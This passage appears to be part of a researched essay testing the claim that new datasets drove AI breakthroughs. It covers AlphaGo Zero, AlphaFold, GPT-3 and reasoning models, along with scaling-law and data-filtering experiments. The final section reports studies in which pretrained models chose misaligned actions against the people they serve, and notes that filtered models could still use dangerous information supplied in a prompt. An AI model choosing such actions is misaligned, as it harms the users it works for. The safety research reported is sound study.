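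These four changes all lower the ratio, but it is just as easy to choose dates that raise it. Dating convolutional networks from the neocognitron of 1980 and Q-learning from Watkins's thesis of 1989, while leaving the other dates alone, raises the ratio to 7.6. So 2.4 is no more correct than 6.8, and the example shows only that the result depends heavily on the dating rule.

### Advances after 2015

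Later advances are a useful test, since Wissner-Gross could not have chosen them to fit his claim. The first one that fits it poorly came the year after the essay. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules alone. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search uses these suggestions to find better moves. The network then trains to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which makes the next round of search stronger. Starting from random play, the program generated 4.9 million games in about three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had begun by learning from human games.

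The team also trained a network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. It was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. In another experiment, they trained four network designs on the same games. The newest design rated about 1,200 Elo points higher than the oldest, where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. In the company's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) specifically credit the algorithmic change with making the system so much more powerful and efficient.

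AlphaGo Zero therefore has no key dataset whose release could be dated. Go itself could be counted as a training environment, as Wissner-Gross in effect did with the Atari games, but its rules are thousands of years old. Besides its algorithm, the program needed the compute to make its own examples. At 1,600 simulations per move and roughly 200 moves per game, its 4.9 million games required more than a trillion simulations.

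AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive much older than its algorithm. The archive opened in 1971, yet Zha and colleagues count AlphaFold as a breakthrough that waited for data. According to *The data universe of structural biology*, researchers had recognised by the 1960s that such data could help predict structures. AlphaFold 2 won the field's blind test in 2020 with a network that borrowed heavily from the transformer of 2017. On these dates, the breakthrough came 49 years after the dataset and three years after the algorithm.

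The archive DeepMind used was far larger than the archive of 1971. It began with seven structures and held about 170,000 by its fiftieth anniversary, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*. *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* gives 9,250 new structures for 2011 alone, more than were added in the archive's first 25 years. DeepMind trained on structures released up to April 2018, and counting from that date instead of 1971 cuts the dataset lag to two years.

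However, DeepMind's rivals could download the same archive. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone in the 2020 test, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) They attribute this to a design that learns "far more efficiently from the limited data" in the archive. They also tested how much the system relied on its collections of related protein sequences. Removing a huge database that they had helped to build for the purpose lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, and removing a similar public one lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1. So the system needed data of this kind, but it worked almost as well when only one of the two collections was removed.

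For GPT-3, almost any result is possible, depending on how the dataset is dated. OpenAI released the model in 2020, three years after the transformer. Most of its training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008, though OpenAI used pages collected between 2016 and 2019. If the dataset is dated to 2008, the algorithm came later, which fits Morris's remark that transformers "unlocked" the web. In his Freethink forecast, too, the data exists before the algorithms and compute needed to use it. He expects YouTube to be a major new source of training data once models become efficient enough or computers powerful enough.

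ChatGPT fits the essay best. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 using a 2017 method for learning from human judgements, but its contractors had only just produced the conversations and ratings used to train it. Earlier that year, OpenAI had trained a small model on only some tens of thousands of prompts, demonstrations and ratings, and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. But this worked because both models had already learned from a vast amount of general text.

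The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 are harder to attribute to either data or algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method, which gave a language model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct ones. In one version, which used no human-written examples of reasoning, accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The learning method was a 2024 variant of an idea from 1992. Mathematics problems with known answers and compilers that can check code are far older than either. The missing ingredient was probably a base model that could already get some answers right, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Such a model is a product of earlier data, algorithms and compute, so it doesn't fit in a tally that lists only datasets and algorithms.

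| Advance | Year | Algorithm lag (years) | Dataset lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 0 (its own training method) or 11 (Monte Carlo tree search) | No dataset |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | 0 (its own network) or 3 (transformer) | 2 (newest structures) or 49 (founding of the archive) |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 (transformer) or about 70 (Shannon) | 1 (newest web pages) or 12 (Common Crawl) |
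| ChatGPT | 2022 | 5 (learning from human judgements) | 0 (its contractors' conversations and ratings) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 1 (newest variant) or 33 (policy gradients) | Unclear; suitable problems are decades old |

The proofs of famous open problems that AI agents found in 2026 raise the same difficulty. No dataset could have contained the solutions, because nobody had them. The published literature of mathematics mattered, but most of it is older than the algorithms. More recent candidates are the proof-checking language Lean, which appeared in 2013, and its library of formal mathematics, which volunteers began in 2017. However, Lean is closer to a training environment or a checker than to a collection of examples. The agents also produced and tested enormous numbers of their own attempts, which takes compute. There may be no good answer to which dataset was key.

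### How the essay's forecasts turned out

Machines have since passed human examinations and the Turing test, two of the three things Wissner-Gross forecast. They took somewhat longer than "a few years" suggests, and they did it by means other than the matching datasets he had in mind.

AI systems succeeded at examinations first. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. Later analysts thought this ranking too generous but did not dispute the pass. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams, although some of the questions were in its training text, and found that the ability came mainly from the general first stage of training. By 2025, leading systems performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,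 2026) attributes much of the recent progress to techniques applied after that first stage, including refining models for particular tasks and letting them use more compute before they answer. Refinement for particular tasks is closer to what Wissner-Gross had in mind, but it came on top of general training.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. People picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds 15-minute conversations, in which people picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

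Whether GPT-4.5 passed depended on its prompt, not on a special conversational dataset. It passed when the researchers gave it a page of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When they told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, with some background on the game, its score dropped to 36%. Conversational data did help make GPT-4.5 a usable chatbot before the test.

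A Finnish experiment is further evidence that a matching dataset isn't needed. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which makes up little of the text that models learn from. They had the model write its own instructions for playing a human. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language style did especially badly, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. The sample is too small to rule out that people do moderately better than chance, but the model did far better than the researchers had predicted.

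All these systems descend from the transformer, which did not exist when Wissner-Gross wrote. This doesn't prove that the algorithms of 2016 were inadequate, because another architecture might have worked, as Morris suggests. The essay's view of hardware nearly holds for GPT-3. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which a thousand of the best graphics chips of 2016 could have done in about a year at full speed. In practice the training would have taken several times longer, and GPT-4 needed far more computation.

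Creative writing is the hardest forecast to score, because readers disagree about what "human-level" means. It is also where a matching dataset has helped most clearly. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared language models with trained writers at imitating well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only instructions and examples, but they preferred ChatGPT's versions after the researchers trained it further on each author's complete works. The passages were at most 450 words long, so this isn't yet the long-form composition that Wissner-Gross predicted.

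## Experiments and statistics on data, algorithms and compute

Unlike a list of dates, an experiment can show, at least on a small scale, what would have happened with more data, a better algorithm or a bigger computer, because researchers can hold two of the three fixed and change the other. Most of these experiments use language models and cover only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

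### A formula for model size and data

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a formula:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

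The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on.

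The table applies the formula to DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and to a hypothetical small model. It uses the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited text | Gain from doubling size | Gain from doubling text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
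| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Small model | 1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.357 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.017 |

Gopher was short of text, so doubling its text would have helped nearly three times as much as doubling its size. The small model is limited more by its size. Even unlimited text could lower its loss by only 0.075, about as much as doubling its size would. Chinchilla's size and text are close to balanced. DeepMind trained it with roughly Gopher's compute, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, over seven points more than Gopher.

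Hoffmann and colleagues note that their models were trained on less than the whole corpus, so the text was already available, even though data looks like the bottleneck here. Developers had been following a 2020 rule that recommended 5.5 times the weights but only 1.8 times the text for ten times the compute. They lacked a better rule, and it is hard to say whether such a rule counts as data or as an algorithm.

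Later work has corrected the formula's constants. Those in the original paper implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early. Their corrected constants give about 20. The best ratio hardly changes with compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that it varies as compute to the power (a − b)/(a + b), and a and b are almost equal. With the corrected constants, a thousand times more compute lowers the ratio by only about 16%.

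The ratio of 20 minimises the loss for a given training budget, but developers often have other priorities. They now deliberately train small models on far more text than the ratio prescribes, because small models are cheaper to run, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The formula also becomes less accurate the further one extrapolates it to larger training runs, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026).

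The choice of text may also change the constants, but one striking example is weak evidence for this. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' results give a best model size of 40 billion weights on one dataset and 73 billion on another. The 40 billion figure comes from the faulty fit, and the corrected constants give about 72 billion, which removes most of the difference.

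A bigger gap in the formula is that it treats all tokens as equal. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a term for data quality and test it by adding noise to training data. They find that cleaner data can make up for a smaller model, and that moderate noise does less harm than one might expect. Real web pages differ in more than noise, so measuring the effect of choosing better ones requires separate experiments.

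### Changing only the data

The largest public test of this kind is *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a competition in which everyone trains the same model in the same way and only the training text differs. It provides 240 trillion tokens of web text from Common Crawl, fixed training recipes for models of up to 7 billion weights, and 53 test tasks. The organizers ran 416 experiments to start it off.

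Models with 7 billion weights scored similarly when trained on four well-known older datasets, from 34.2 to 36.9 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Filtering made a larger difference. The best filter was a simple program that scores a page by its words and short phrases, and Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of pages. The resulting model scored 35.7 when they trained the filter to look for text like Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they trained it to look for text like answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum that explains things simply.

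They also compared their finished dataset with FineWeb-Edu, a strong rival, by training a 7-billion-weight model on 280 billion tokens of each. The model trained on their dataset scored 50.8% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. Guessing gives 25%. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result, since removing suspected overlaps with the test from the new dataset did not lower the score.

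So better data can make a large difference with no change to the model. However, the improvement came from using a machine-learning program to choose among pages that anyone could already download. This doesn't fit well with Wissner-Gross's account, in which a newly collected dataset becomes available.

Li and colleagues lacked the resources to test models above 7 billion weights or to measure properly how much results vary between identical runs. Their models were also weaker at code and mathematics. A fixed training recipe can also favour some datasets. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a similar set of comparisons, chose its recipe using two datasets and applied it to the rest without retuning, so some datasets might do better with a different recipe.

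A successor, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), selects web pages that resemble the practice questions of standard tests. In over 500 training runs, models trained on these pages matched the performance of models trained on the DataComp-LM dataset with about 2.1 times less compute, and of models trained on unfiltered text with 4.7 times less. Some of that gain comes from choosing pages that resemble the tests used to measure it. But pages chosen to resemble a different set of tests still did as well as DataComp-LM or better.

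The same experiments suggest that filtering matters less as models grow. With 10²⁰ operations of compute, it was best to keep only the top 3% of the text, while at 10²³ the best share is about 30%. Small experiments therefore tend to overstate how much strict filtering helps a large model.

### Changing only the algorithm

Estimates of how much algorithms have improved usually come from statistics on past models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted an extended version of the scaling formula to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, though they did not directly observe a gain that large. The eight-month estimate is rough. The paper's first version had a 95%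 interval of 5 to 14 months, and the conference version has a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

This method cannot separate better algorithms from better data, because it lets each weight and token count for more every year without identifying the cause. If a model from 2022 needs half as many tokens as one from 2018 to reach the same loss, its algorithm may learn more from each token, or its developers may have found better text.

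Ho and colleagues attribute 81% of the progress between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to larger models and more text, 2.1% to better use of weights and 16.8% to better use of text. Nearly all the "algorithmic" progress is in the last category, and it could be progress in data instead. Researchers also tended to introduce new methods and larger models together, which makes their effects hard to separate too.

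Experiments avoid this problem by training old and new designs on the same text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, switched off improvements to small models, one at a time and then together. They also compared transformers with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token after another. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

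Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 7.9 and 22,000 to scale, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as they used more compute. They extrapolated this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a total saving of about 3,360 times. Within that total, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives the first two changes 88% of the gain.

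If this is right, a single algorithm from 2017, the transformer, produced most of the improvement, which fits poorly with the view that the key algorithms were already in the literature. The transformer also needed a lot of compute to show its value, so someone testing it on a small computer could reasonably have thought it a modest improvement.

The weak point of Gundlach and colleagues' study is its extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho objects that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in the slope would greatly change the factor of 352, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on datasets. They guess from other people's work that better data saved a factor of three at most, and call this highly uncertain.

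Algorithms can also make up for some missing data when compute is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on compute. They repeated the text many times, used stronger safeguards against memorising it, enlarged the models and averaged the predictions of several. They estimated that the best combination could match the ordinary method trained on 5.17 times as much text.

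At larger sizes, improvements to the transformer look modest beside improvements to data. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of up to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens of the same text. Adding a simple layer that mixes each token with the three before it reduced the training text needed to reach a given MMLU score by about 30% at the largest size. The average score on 13 tests rose by 0.8 points. For comparison, Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's finding that changing the dataset, with the same model size and number of tokens, moved a similar average by 3 to 7 points. However, this comparison covers only one change to the algorithm, and Nvidia's dataset included text that language models had rewritten.

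### How much algorithmic progress is data progress?

Several people now think that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), partly on the grounds that the models themselves changed little between 2022 and 2024, when developers mainly made them larger. Millidge adds that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Ho finds the argument plausible and notes that developers spend billions of dollars on data. He thinks that better data matters, as do a few algorithms whose advantage grows with scale, but he isn't sure that the two together explain the measured gains.

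The most direct test so far is Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. Because losses on different datasets aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

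Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures suggest more overlap. Over six years, independent savings should multiply to about 44-fold, but the combined saving of 1.57 times a year comes to only about 15-fold, barely more than for data alone.

Two features of the design favour data. The oldest recipe is GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch to transformers, the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. The experiment also uses about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, and strict filtering helps small models most. Patel and Han acknowledge this second problem, arguing that better models may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them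 into memory. Their experiment could not measure that.

Data probably contributed more than algorithms to the efficiency of small transformers after 2019. Nobody has run the same comparison on models as large as the leading ones, or on the later stages of training, which Bengio and colleagues say account for a growing share of recent gains.

### The influence of a small dataset

Datasets can also help by making experiments quick. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025) studied this in the history of deep learning in *How small is big enough?* They used interviews, a survey and citations to 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that trained models on open labelled datasets. They focused on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Its labelling began at a 2008 summer school, where the labellers, mostly graduate students, worked under Geoffrey Hinton and two of his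 students, Alex Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair.

CIFAR-10 was small enough for a personal computer and varied enough to be a real test, so researchers could try one design after another without many expensive machines. Krizhevsky went on to build AlexNet, and Souza and colleagues argue that trying out designs on CIFAR-10 helped make success on the far larger ImageNet possible. Many of the researchers they surveyed had learned the field with CIFAR-10 and now teach with it.

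Papers that used CIFAR-10 drew many academic citations early on and have continued to draw more citations from patents. ImageNet remains more prominent in the scientific literature. This supports Wissner-Gross's advice to build datasets with research communities around them, but for a different reason than his. CIFAR-10 was valuable largely because it helped people improve algorithms, as shared recordings had done in speech recognition. Souza and colleagues also think datasets could help in this way only once computing power was no longer the main obstacle.

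Citations can't show how much later deep learning would have arrived without CIFAR-10. Another small set of images might have served just as well. Good researchers may have chosen CIFAR-10 because everyone else used it, in which case their papers would have done well with another dataset. Patents cite papers for many reasons, including legal caution, so a citation doesn't mean the invention depended on the paper.

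### Making AI safer through its data

Wissner-Gross had no experiments to cite when he suggested that friendly datasets might be simpler than friendly algorithms. Researchers have since tested versions of the idea by changing models' pretraining data.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether models behave badly partly because their training text describes so much bad behavior by AI. The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on text without most discussion of AI. They trained two more with extra machine-written documents, about 1% of the training text, which showed AI systems acting well for one model and badly for the other. They measured how often each model chose a misaligned action, meaning one against the interests of the people it should serve. The rate was 45% with ordinary text, 51% with the bad examples and 9% with the good ones. Removing most discussion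 of AI also helped, but much less than adding good examples.

This is a large effect for 1% of the text, and it supports the essay's suggestion better than one might have expected. But the models were small by current standards, and choosing a good answer to a written question is much easier than behaving well over days of work with real tools. Later chatbot training also shrank the differences but did not remove them. Somebody still had to decide what good behaviour looks like before the documents could describe it, so part of the problem of designing a friendly algorithm remains.

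Removing text from training data seems to work better for dangerous knowledge than for behaviour. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out material related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, in tests of up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed more than ten times sooner. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering is a much weaker safeguard for a model that can search the web.
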